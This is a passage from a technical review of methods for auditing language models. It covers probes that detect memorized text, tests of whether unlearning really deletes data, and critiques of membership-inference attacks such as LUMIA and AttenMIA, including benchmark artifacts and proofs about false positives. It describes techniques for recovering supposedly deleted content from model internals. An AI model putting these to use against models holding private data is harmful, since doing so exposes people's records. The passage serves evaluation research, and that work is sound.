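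With one random network, $p$ can't go below 0.5, and with a hundred it can reach about 0.01. The paper's example is a probe for whether a film review is positive, applied to BERT, an older language model. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish it from probes on 100 random networks at any layer. The Pythia-70M result may well pass such a test at the deeper layers. The figure to report would be the increase over the random networks, which is 0.135 for the mean gap.

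### The probe after unlearning

If the model needed the probe's direction to recite, removing that direction would delete the text. Rupa and Andy tried this at depth four of Pythia-70M by subtracting from each activation vector $h$ its component along the probe's direction $\hat w$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

The gap at that depth fell from 0.643 to 0.161, though later layers partly rebuilt it. The model kept reciting the memorized texts, and their log-probability fell by only 0.053 to 0.116 per token, which lowers a token's probability by at most about 11%. Recitation therefore hardly depends on what the probe measures at that depth. This explains how a model could stop reciting a text while the signal remains. It also makes the signal weaker evidence that the model still stores the text, because a direction that recitation doesn't need could remain after the text is lost.

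Rupa and Andy first tested deletion on a tiny four-layer model trained to recall one secret sentence with certainty. Of five published unlearning methods, four made the secret very improbable, and the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 after all five. That figure means little because the probe is bound to succeed when the memorized class contains only one text, as they acknowledge about a later series of such models. They also tested whether the probe could distinguish "Orion is 88492" from "Orion is 12345". Its accuracy was again 1.000, and they conclude that it wasn't using the completion. But the two inputs are identical up to the number, so the probe can only have distinguished them by the number.

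A version with nine secrets allows a real leave-one-out test. In that version, MEMIT, which directly edits the weights that store an association, reduced the probability of the secrets from 0.978 to 0.00008, but the probe still read 1.000.

The paper compared four published methods with its own on Pythia-70M. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the target texts, and NPO is a more restrained variant. RMU pushes the activations for those texts in a random direction, and IDK trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the loss on other text, so a higher figure means a more damaged model.

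| Version | Drop in log-probability of target texts, per token | Perplexity on other text | Probe at depth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| IDK | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |
| Rupa and Andy's method | 3.25 | 216 | 1.000 |

RMU barely affected recitation here, so its row doesn't test deletion. Gradient ascent and NPO thoroughly suppressed recitation of the texts but badly damaged the model, and the probe's reading did not change.

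To see what accuracy chance alone could produce, Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best accuracy at any depth from two to six. It reached 0.929 or more in 5 percent of shufflings. The original model's reading at depth six only equals that threshold, as do the readings after gradient ascent, NPO and IDK. The threshold is a little too strict for this comparison, because it allows for picking the best of five depths, and a threshold for depth six alone would be lower. But the readings are also coarse. The values 0.857, 0.929 and 1.000 correspond to 12, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 14, so the rows seem to differ by only one or two classifications. The thirty-text set gave a much clearer signal, but the unlearning comparison used the set of seven.

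A high reading after unlearning could also come from the unlearning itself. The auditor fits a new probe on the altered model, with the targeted texts as the memorized class. If unlearning changes the model's response to all of those texts in the same way, for example by making it refuse each one, the new probe can use that shared change to identify them. Applying the same unlearning to texts that the model had never memorized would show how large this effect is.

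### When the probe gets everything wrong

The last row of the table contains a trap that Rupa and Andy found in their own results. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to make each memorized text look like its control, but only along the direction that a probe currently uses. With $d_i$ as the difference between the activation vectors of memorized text $i$ and its control, the penalty at each depth is proportional to

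$$\sum_i (\hat w \cdot d_i)^2,$$

and they refit $\hat w$ every 25 steps. Afterwards, a new probe at depth six put every held-out text in the wrong class. Its raw accuracy was 0.000, and an auditor who expects accuracy to fall when a text is erased might take that for complete success.

Erasure should bring the accuracy to about 0.5. A probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone can swap its two answers. Rupa and Andy therefore report the orientation-corrected accuracy,

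$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \max(\text{accuracy},\ 1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

which turns 0.000 into the 1.000 in the table. Under the leave-one-out protocol, averaged over four training runs, the raw figure was 0.107 and the corrected one 0.893. On GPT-2 Medium, a related method gave 0.061 and 0.939. They also audited ten configurations of the nine-secret model both ways, and the correction changed the highest reading only for the three that had been trained with their method.

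The correction makes chance results look better because it turns every reading below 0.5 into one above 0.5. A useless probe averages 0.656 after correction with seven texts and 0.572 with thirty. Mistral-7B's corrected reading of 0.583 after alignment is therefore not evidence that anything survived at the depths in question. Corrected readings need a threshold computed from shuffled labels, such as the 0.929 above, and the four-run average of 0.893 is below that threshold.

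Brain-imaging researchers have also seen below-chance accuracy, and their explanations suggest that a reversed probe may not always reveal surviving information. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) describes the simplest case. If a dataset has equally many examples of two classes, leaving one example out for testing puts its class in the minority among the rest, so a classifier that always guesses the majority class is wrong every time. Rupa and Andy avoid this by holding out a text together with its control. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) describe a subtler case, in which they predicted people's gender from brain scans after removing the effect of brain size. When they removed that effect from the whole dataset before splitting the data for testing, accuracy could fall significantly below chance. Removing it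 separately within each split fixed this.

Alignment might produce the same artifact, because it trains on all the pairs that the audit later holds out one by one. For example, if it leaves three pairs with differences of +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, the differences add up to zero. Without the first pair, the average difference is −1, so a probe fitted to the other two gets the first one wrong. Without either of the others, the average is +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. Reversing the probe's answers would then make them correct for these three texts but not for a new one. Aligning the model on some memorized texts and auditing it on others would test whether this happens, but an accuracy of 0.000 is not evidence of erasure either way.

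Other evidence suggests that alignment left a good deal behind. It had adjusted only the last token's activations. When Rupa and Andy gave a new probe the activations averaged over all tokens, its corrected accuracy was 0.914 to 0.955 at depths three to five. Aligning those averages instead lowered the same kind of probe's accuracy to between 0.548 and 0.568. The best of eight kinds of classifier still reached 0.789 at depth three.

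### A student that imitates a clean model

Distillation produced the most puzzling result. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Rupa and Andy trained a teacher on the prefixes of the nine secrets and nine controls, with a new random continuation every time, so that it had no fixed text to memorize. The student was the model that had memorized the secrets. After distillation, the student gave the secrets a probability of about 0.00003 and predicted other text as well as before. Yet at depth three, the probe's reading was 0.922 for the student and 0.589 for the teacher. The teacher's highest reading at any depth was 0.661.

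The low readings for the teacher support the probe, because they show that the prefixes alone don't produce high readings. Distillation also treated secrets and controls the same way, so the deletion itself is unlikely to have caused the student's high reading. Rupa and Andy conclude that a model can copy a clean model's behavior and still keep an internal geometry that the clean model lacks.

It is less clear what that geometry contains. The student may still store the secrets without outputting them, or it may have lost them and kept only a distinction between prefixes that once had a fixed continuation and prefixes that did not. Nothing in distillation trains the student to remove such a harmless distinction, and the readings at the first three depths barely changed. The probe could read 0.922 in either case, but the model still holds the text only in the first. An auditor who took the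 reading as proof of storage might reject a deletion that had worked.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer some support for the first interpretation. They trained a 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. When they trained it on Korean again, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same teacher learned Korean at about the teacher's pace, so something useful had survived in the original weights. But knowing a language is very different from storing a particular sentence. The equivalent test for Rupa and Andy's student would be to compare how fast it and the clean teacher learn the secrets. Rupa and Andy did find that the secrets returned within one to three training steps after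 several other edits, but that speed is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison.

In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), several unlearning methods brought an image classifier's accuracy on a forgotten class to zero or nearly zero, while a linear probe could still identify 70 to 83 percent of its images. This does not prove that the classifier retained the class, because *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports substantial probe accuracy even for a model that had never seen the forgotten class. Features learned from other images are apparently enough to separate the new ones. Probe accuracy after deletion therefore needs to be compared with probe accuracy on a model that never saw the deleted data. For a large language model, getting such a model usually means the expensive retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

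### From a probe score to readable text

Rupa and Andy tested sets of five to thirty texts, mostly licenses and other boilerplate, in models of up to 7 billion weights. They suggest testing larger models and other kinds of text next, and pairing the probe with attempts at extraction. Extraction matters most for an audit, because a probe score of 0.9 means that two groups of texts remain distinguishable but can't be used to recover specific content, such as a phone number.

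Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, come closer to recovering content. They train a decoder for each layer rather than a classifier. Each decoder is a copy of the model's final step, which turns activations into words. They fit it on 80 percent of the questions and answers that the model was supposed to forget and test it on the rest. For example, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. When asked for the year after unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer. Across three benchmarks, the decoders generally recovered more than the models' own output did. RMU had looked successful under linear probes but leaked considerably more under this test, so a linear probe can also miss information that remains.

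These decoders are evidence that someone with white-box access and related training examples can still recover some deleted content. How much content leaks is harder to judge, because a decoder trained on hundreds of similar questions may learn to guess plausible answers. The natural baseline would be the same decoder on a model that had never seen the material.

The leave-one-out probe can also miss memorized text. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret until the model predicted it almost perfectly, then applied a probe fitted to naturally memorized texts. Its accuracy on the secret was 0.500 at every depth except one, where it was 0.521. They then inserted five secrets and fitted a probe to those instead, but its accuracy on the held-out secret was only 0.514. Memorization from fast fine-tuning apparently leaves a different trace from memorization during the original training,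 or none that a linear probe can find. Fine-tuning a model on a company's customer records is closer to this case than to that of the MIT license, so a reading of 0.5 would not show that a customer's record had been deleted.

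## Probes for training data, and a classifier that never sees the model

Slonski trained a probe on texts that a model recites, and so did Rupa and Andy. Many disputes are instead about membership, meaning whether a text was in the training data at all, because a developer may have trained a model on a book or a medical record that it cannot recite. Membership inference means guessing this from the model's behavior or internals. Researchers call a method for doing so an attack, since a correct guess can reveal something private. The papers on LUMIA and AttenMIA, two attacks based on internal signals, report near-perfect scores on a popular benchmark, but a classifier that uses only the text scores almost as well.

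### Averaged activations, one probe per layer

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, ran texts of known membership through the Pythia models and GPT-Neo, another family trained on the Pile. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, they averaged the activation vectors $a_l(t_j)$ at each layer $l$:

$$A_l(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_l(t_j).$$

Each text thus becomes one vector per layer, whatever its length. They trained a separate probe on each layer's vectors, using 80 percent of the texts, and measured its AUC on the other 20 percent. They repeated this three times with different samples, averaged the results, and reported the best layer. They call the probes linear, but each is a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than logistic regression.

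One memorized paragraph in a long document hardly changes the average, so the method is better for auditing whole texts than for checking whether a model memorized a single address or phone number.

Reporting only the best layer also makes a probe look better than it is. Most of the datasets had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which leaves about 200 of each for testing. At that size, a useless probe's AUC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 in a single run, and Pythia 12B has 36 layers to choose from. A best-layer AUC of 0.55 could therefore easily arise by chance, but the 0.99 that LUMIA achieved on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia excerpts, could not.

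### Attention that drifts between layers

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used attention weights. For a text of $T$ tokens, each attention head produces a table $A$ with $T$ rows, and row $i$ shows how token $i$'s attention is divided among the positions. Zaree and colleagues expected these tables to change in a more orderly way from layer to layer when the model had trained on the text. They compared each head's table with that of the corresponding head in the next layer, using the correlation between the tables, the size of their difference, and the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

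They also tracked where attention is centered. For token $i$, the center is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} j \, A_{i,j}.$$

If the third token of a text gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the first three positions, its center is 1.4. If the next layer reverses the weights, the center moves to 2.6, a drift of 1.2. The classifier also uses the mean and variance of the drift over all tokens as features.

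A second version of the attack changes the text and measures the response. Zaree and colleagues deleted some tokens, replaced some with unrelated ones, or put an unrelated passage in front. With $A'$ as the table for the changed text, the response of a head is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{KL}\left(A_i \,\|\, A'_i\right).$$

A small neural network then learned to separate members from non-members using the features of all heads and layers. It trained on four fifths of each dataset and classified the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been classified.

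On 32-token excerpts from WikiMIA, the second version had an AUC of 0.996 with Llama2-13B and found 87.9 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A plain loss test had an AUC of 0.676 and found 4.8 percent at the same false positive rate. If the result carried over to real disputes, it would meet the demand for a high true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

The paper gives opposite explanations of why the second version works. Zaree and colleagues first report that deleting seven tokens shifts attention more in members, arguing that the deletion turns a memorized text into an unfamiliar one. Later they write that members "tend to maintain more stable attention concentration under perturbations" and that non-members shift more. Both observations could be correct, since they come from different models and datasets. But the neural network learns whichever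 direction separates the two groups, so its high score supports neither explanation.

The effect of length is also puzzling. On Llama2-13B, AttenMIA's true positive rate fell from 87.9 percent at 32 tokens to 74.5 percent at 64 and 61.0 percent at 128. Zaree and colleagues suggest that short excerpts concentrate the signal. But in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that several output-based attacks on Pythia 6.9B generally improved as texts lengthened from 64 to 256 words, as one would expect if each extra word added evidence. AttenMIA may have done worse on long excerpts because its network had fewer of them to learn from.

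### Reading the date

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, asked how well someone could tell members from non-members on such benchmarks without the model. WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. A model trained in between has probably seen the older pages and cannot have seen the newer ones, so the labels are sound. But the two groups also come from different periods, which a reader can often tell from the text.

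Das and colleagues first extracted every date in an excerpt and called the excerpt a member if the latest date was before 2023. This found 52.3 percent of members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the best published attack, which did use a model. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, and it found 94.7 percent.

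LUMIA's comparison table lists an AUC of 0.987 for this blind baseline, against 0.99 for the probe. LUMIA's test set has about 50 excerpts of each class, which gives about 2,500 pairs of a member and a non-member, and the difference in AUC amounts to about eight of those pairs. AttenMIA's 0.996 is also barely above the baseline, and Zaree and colleagues did not run a blind baseline. Both attacks may therefore have learned to recognize when a text was written, much as a probe can learn genre. They may also detect membership, but a score on WikiMIA is not evidence that they do.

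This would matter a great deal in a real dispute, such as one over whether a model trained on a publisher's article from 2015. A probe that has learned the period will flag the article whether or not the developer collected it. Its false positive rate on 2015 articles that the developer never collected could be close to 90 percent, although it is 1 percent on the benchmark. He and colleagues defend WikiMIA by arguing that separating members from later texts has practical uses. That may be true, but anyone who needs to know whether a text is older than a model can usually look up the date.

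Das and colleagues found blind classifiers that beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they examined. Some of the differences between members and non-members were easy to overlook. One dataset compares old books that were already on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, with books from the same decades that the library added later. In the meantime, the library had changed the ending of a link in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html". A classifier that used such details found 55.1 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the best attack. Another dataset takes its members from arXiv papers of February 2023 and its non-members from March. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template.

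On a few of these datasets, LUMIA did much better than the blind classifiers. For arXiv papers from before and after the Pile's cutoff, its AUC was 0.86, against 0.756 for the blind baseline. This is better evidence than WikiMIA provides, but a large model's activations encode far more about topic and style than word counts do. A fairer baseline would be the same probe applied to a model of similar size that was trained on neither group of papers.

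The layers involved also suggest that LUMIA's probes weren't detecting memorization. On the datasets with a time difference between members and non-members, the probes for Pythia worked best around layers 4 and 5, while Dentan and colleagues found recall of memorized text mainly in the last layers. The labels for one dataset are also doubtful. Its members were originally arXiv papers from before March 2023, chosen for a model with different training data, but the arXiv papers in Pythia's training data, the Pile, end in July 2020. Unless Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, some of the "members" behind LUMIA's AUC of 0.93 are papers that Pythia was not trained on.

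### How a filter creates the difference

In MIMIR, the other benchmark that both attacks used, members and non-members come from the same period. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, built it from the Pile, taking members from the training set and non-members from the test set. On the deduplicated Pythia models, none of five output-based attacks exceeded an AUC of 0.6 for any source except GitHub, a code-sharing site.

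One reason, Duan and colleagues suspected, was that many non-members share passages with training texts and so aren't completely new to the model. They measured this with $n$-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For a non-member of $m$ words, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \dots x_{i+n-1} \text{ occurs in some training text}\},$$

the share of its $n$-grams that appear anywhere in the training data. A ten-word sentence has four 7-grams. If two of them occur in the training data, the overlap is 50 percent. The average 7-gram overlap was 32.5 percent for Wikipedia, 41.0 percent for the medical papers of PubMed Central and 72.8 percent for a collection of generated mathematics problems.

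MIMIR therefore comes in three versions, each keeping only the non-members whose overlap is below a set limit. The loosest allows up to 80 percent overlap in 13-grams, the next up to 20 percent in 13-grams, and the strictest up to 20 percent in 7-grams. LUMIA's table gives the following AUCs for the deduplicated Pythia 12B. The loss figures come from Duan and colleagues. The adjusted loss subtracts another model's loss on the same text, to account for some texts being harder to predict.

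| Texts and method | Mildest filter | Middle filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, LUMIA | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.980 |
| PubMed, loss | 0.506 | 0.534 | 0.780 |
| PubMed, adjusted loss | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics, LUMIA | 0.600 | 0.746 | 0.950 |
| Mathematics, loss | 0.485 | 0.673 | 0.921 |
| Mathematics, adjusted loss | 0.514 | 0.443 | 0.414 |
| Wikipedia, LUMIA | 0.570 | 0.590 | 0.690 |
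| Wikipedia, loss | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia, adjusted loss | 0.578 | 0.590 | 0.677 |

The model is the same in every column and the filter removes only non-members, so LUMIA's rise on PubMed from 0.58 to 0.98 must come from the choice of non-members. Medical papers are full of standard sentences, such as "written informed consent was obtained from all participants", and a typical paper in the test set shares two fifths of its 7-grams with the training data. The filter allows at most a fifth, which removes the typical papers and keeps the oddly worded ones, while the members still contain the usual proportion of standard sentences. A classifier can then separate the two groups by how closely a text resembles an ordinary medical paper, without any information about what the model memorized.

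The adjusted loss supports this explanation. If the strict filter had mainly uncovered a real trace of training, the adjusted loss should have risen along with the plain loss. On PubMed, it rose by less than 0.04 while the plain loss rose by 0.27, and on the mathematics problems it fell. The unusual non-members are evidently harder for any model to predict. This evidence is imperfect because the second model may have trained on some of the same texts, in which case the subtraction also removes part of a real signal. On Wikipedia, the adjusted loss rose from 0.578 to 0.677. Part of that increase may be legitimate, because removing non-members that share passages with training texts makes the two groups differ more in what the model has seen.

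Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why removing duplicates after the data has been split, even carefully, can make members and non-members differ. If a rare document has two copies and both land in the training set, deduplication keeps one. If both land in the test set, both survive when the filter only compares test documents with the training set. Rare documents then make up a larger share of the non-members than of the members. Wang and colleagues cite a bag-of-words classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on one version of MIMIR. They argue that the only clean procedure is to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random, which nobody can do for a model that has already been trained.

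### The version of MIMIR that AttenMIA used

AttenMIA also scored high on MIMIR. On Pythia 6.9B, its perturbation version had an AUC of 0.97 for PubMed, 1.0 for GitHub and the mathematics problems, and 0.73 for Wikipedia. Zaree and colleagues don't say which MIMIR filter they used, and the results mean little without that information. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) gives a separate table for each filter.

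The version of the data that Zaree and colleagues used can be inferred indirectly from their baselines. For Pythia 6.9B, they list AUCs of 0.70 on PubMed and 0.86 on the mathematics problems for an attack that uses perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order as loss. In LUMIA's table, the loss test does as well as that only under the strictest filter. It scores 0.534 and 0.673 under the middle filter, and the difference in model size is far too small to explain the gap. The baseline figures exactly match those of He and colleagues, so they only identify the version that He and colleagues used. But if Zaree and colleagues ran their own attack on a different version, their comparison with the baselines would be meaningless, so the strictest filter is by far the most likely. It also changes the non-members the most. Zaree and colleagues ran no blind baseline on it, so their 0.97 on PubMed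 can't be attributed to memorization.

They also tested Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile, and the attack's AUC on GitHub and HackerNews changed by at most 0.01. They conclude that deduplication is too weak a defense. A classifier that uses only the text would produce the same result, because deduplicating the training data doesn't change the text being classified.

In the one AttenMIA test that used neither benchmark, Zaree and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the first few words of web pages and used their classifier to rank the continuations. The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with how closely the continuations matched the real pages, compared with 0.32 for the best older method. They calculated the correlation from only the 1,000 closest and 1,000 poorest matches, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation. One of the two successes they print is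 an alphabetical list of countries, which received the highest possible score of 1.0. A model can produce most of that list from general information about country names and alphabetical order, without having stored any particular page.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

These benchmarks leave open whether an attack with white-box access could, in principle, beat one that sees only the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that it could not. Their derivation has three premises:

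1. Training is partly random, and the probability of ending up with weights $\theta$ falls exponentially with the total loss on the training texts: $P(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$. Here $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the loss on text $z_i$, and $T$ sets how random training is.
2. Each training text adds its own term to the sum and influences the weights in no other way.
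3. The best test for a text $z$ compares the probability of the observed weights if $z$ was in the training data with their probability if it was not.

Adding $z$ to the training data multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by $\exp(-\ell(\theta, z)/T)$, followed by a rescaling so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The logarithm of the ratio in the third premise is therefore

$$\log \frac{P(\theta \mid z \text{ in the data})}{P(\theta \mid z \text{ not in the data})} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}.$$

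The weights appear only in $\ell(\theta, z)$, so once an auditor knows the loss on the text, nothing else about the weights helps. The term $\tau(z)$ is roughly the loss that models trained without $z$ would have on it. A loss of 2.0 is suspicious if such models have a loss of 2.6 on the same text, but a loss of 0.9 on a string of clichés is not suspicious if they also have 0.9. The loss threshold therefore has to vary with the text, and estimating it usually means training other models.

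Suri, Zhang and Evans reject the first premise in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). Developers train models with stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, which computes each update from a small random batch of texts. The resulting randomness is greater in directions where the updates from individual texts differ more, so the probability of the final weights doesn't follow the simple exponential formula. With a more realistic distribution, the ratio also depends on the gradient of the loss on $z$, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and on the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes. Two models with the same loss on a text can therefore provide different evidence about whether it was in their training data.

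The second argument seems right, since nobody trains language models in a way that satisfies the first argument's premise. It removes the proof that white-box access is useless, but doesn't show that the access helps much with a large model. Suri, Zhang and Evans built an attack from their result and tested it on small models. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so an auditor would have to approximate it roughly. Both derivations also describe training that has reached a steady state, whereas a language model sees most of its texts only once or twice.

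Neither argument bears much on LUMIA or AttenMIA. The second derivation's extra information is in gradients and curvature, which neither attack measures. And a probe could beat a plain loss test even if Sablayrolles and colleagues were right, because activations may help to estimate how difficult a text is, and hence $\tau(z)$. Under MIMIR's mildest filter, for instance, LUMIA's 0.58 on PubMed is well above the 0.506 of the plain loss but only slightly above the 0.559 of the adjusted loss. That small lead could be luck, given the choice among 36 layers.

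More access to the model has not reliably led to better results in practice either. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only text generated by the model. On the Pile, the attack did about as well as baselines with more access.

### A split made by the order of training

Wang and colleagues found a way to get matching groups from an existing model. Pythia's developers shuffled the Pile before training and published both the order and copies of the model from various stages of training. Wang and colleagues used the deduplicated models at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. Texts used before that step are members, and texts not yet used are non-members. Since the shuffle alone decided which texts came first, the two groups differ only by chance.

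They checked this by training blind classifiers on 4,000 texts from each group and testing them on 1,000 others from each. The classifiers used word counts and BERT representations, and their AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. None was significantly above 0.5. One of the six, ReCaLL, has an AUC of 0.916 on WikiMIA with Pythia 6.9B in AttenMIA's comparison, but it never exceeded 0.498 on the random split.

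Another of the six, MoPe, requires white-box access. It adds random noise to the weights and measures how the loss on the text changes, which gives a crude estimate of curvature. With the smallest model, it found 2.5 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing, but this advantage shrank with larger models. Its AUC was at most 0.504. So at least one signal beyond the loss was of little use on clean data.

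Wang and colleagues did not test probes of activations or attention, so LUMIA and AttenMIA might still detect membership. Anyone could run both attacks on the benchmark, because its code and Pythia's weights are public. Until someone does, there is no good evidence that either attack detects membership in a model's original training data.

Membership may still leave a trace despite the near-chance results. Those results are averages over ordinary texts, most of which the model had seen once, and they agree with Wei and colleagues' AUC of 0.54 for biographies that appeared once in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that attacks improved steadily when a model made more passes through the same data. Wang and colleagues say that attacks may work on some kinds of text, such as program code. They also cite a recent study in which much stronger attacks succeeded by comparing the model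 with many others trained for the purpose, though few auditors could afford to train so many.

Fine-tuned models are easier to audit because developers often train them on a small dataset several times. When He and colleagues tested a Llama model fine-tuned on medical conversations, the perplexity attack had an AUC of 0.86 and found 19.2 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Their own attack, which needs only the words the model outputs, had an AUC of 0.87. A simple test of the output may therefore already be informative for a company's customer records, if the comparison records are of the same kind.

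### Training a classifier on one model and using it on another

LUMIA and AttenMIA both need labeled examples to train their classifiers, and in the experiments these came from the same dataset and model as the texts under test. An outside auditor usually has no list of texts known to be in a model's training data, so the classifier would have to learn from shadow models, which the auditor trains on known texts. Zaree and colleagues write that attention signals generalize across datasets and architectures, but they trained a new classifier for each combination. Their results are evidence that the method works repeatedly on such benchmarks, but not that a classifier trained on one dataset and model works on others.

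*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested transfer directly. Discrete diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. The attack used 46 measurements, taken with different proportions of the text masked. A classifier trained on shadow models, without labels from the target's domain, had an average AUC of 0.858, within 0.020 of a classifier trained with them. With only the attention measurements, the AUC fell to 0.525. Attention added little even to the full set, where each of the four groups of attention measurements contributed less than 0.003.

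Next-word models such as Llama use attention differently, so the result may not apply to them. But it gives a reason to doubt that an auditor could train AttenMIA's classifier on an open model and then apply it to a model whose training data is secret. To train the classifier on the second model instead, the auditor would need the developer to disclose which texts were in the data and which similar ones were not, and a developer willing to do that could search the data for the disputed text.

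## Proving that one document was in the training set

A publisher who accuses a developer of training on one particular article has to convince a judge, and a good average score on a benchmark doesn't settle a single case. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference can never settle it for a large commercial model, however good the attacks become. Their argument runs as follows:

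1. An accusation is convincing only if the method behind it rarely accuses wrongly, so the accuser has to show that its false positive rate is low.
2. The relevant rate is how often the method would flag this document in models trained without it.
3. Nobody can obtain a sample of such models, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining a large model costs too much.
4. Nobody can therefore show that the rate is low, and membership inference cannot prove that the developer used the document.

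To make the relevant rate precise, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer has collected the document $x$ and flips a coin to decide whether to keep it. If the coin lands tails, the developer drops $x$ and trains on the remaining data, $D_0$. The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right],$$

where $f$ is a model that training on $D_0$ could produce, $T$ is the auditor's score, and $S$ is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The probability is over training runs, which differ because training is partly random. Auditors usually estimate something else. They keep the one model they have and count how many other unseen texts they would flag.

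The estimated false positive rate can be far from the true one. In the paper's "bad model" example, models trained without the document have a loss of 0 on it in half of all runs and 1 in the other half, but their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. The auditor concludes that a text was in the training set if its loss is below 0.5. None of the comparison texts has a loss that low, so the estimated false positive rate is 0, but the true rate for this document is 50 percent.

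### Whether the premises hold

An accuser needs a low false positive rate, but other users of the same test may not. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference as a way to pick out candidates for people to check. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, similarly suggest that investigators could use it to decide where to look for further evidence.

Whether the rate has to be about other models is more debatable. As Rezaei and Liu point out, a DNA match probability depends on how common the genetic variants are in the relevant population, so it is a rate over other people. A rate over other documents could work the same way, provided the disputed document doesn't differ from them in any relevant way. The bad-model example is constructed to break that condition. The argument then depends on whether an auditor can find comparable documents that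 the developer certainly did not use, which is difficult in most real audits.

Documents published after the model's training cutoff can serve as known non-members, but a classifier that never sees the model can often tell them from older documents. Using a narrower window around the cutoff makes this harder. Zhang and colleagues discuss a comparison in which simple classifiers could not distinguish arXiv papers from the months just before and just after the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model. But this approach only works for testing documents published in the last weeks before the cutoff. The developer may also have copied the site a year earlier, in which case none of those documents were in the training set, even though older ones were.

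Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, suggest using unpublished drafts as the comparison text instead, since a developer cannot have collected them. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne, because its training data contains so much about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

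Nobody can obtain a version of a commercial model trained without the document, but this is possible for fully open models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) produced a close equivalent for OLMo 2 1B, whose developer publishes its data, code and training order. However, an auditor with access to the training data could just search it for the document.

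White-box access doesn't change the premises. The score $T$ can be anything an auditor computes from the model, including a probe's output, and the formula stays the same. The false positive rate depends on the scores of models trained without the document. The auditor doesn't have those models, and access to the weights only gives more detail about the one being audited. A probe might make fewer errors than a loss test, but the auditor still couldn't measure how many.

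### Random strings chosen before publication

An owner who plans ahead can avoid the problem by choosing the comparison texts before publishing. The owner draws a string $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible strings and puts it in the document as a canary. Later, an auditor scores every string in $\mathcal{X}$ with the model, for example by its loss, and makes an accusation only if the published one ranks among the best $k$. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model does not depend on which string the owner drew, then

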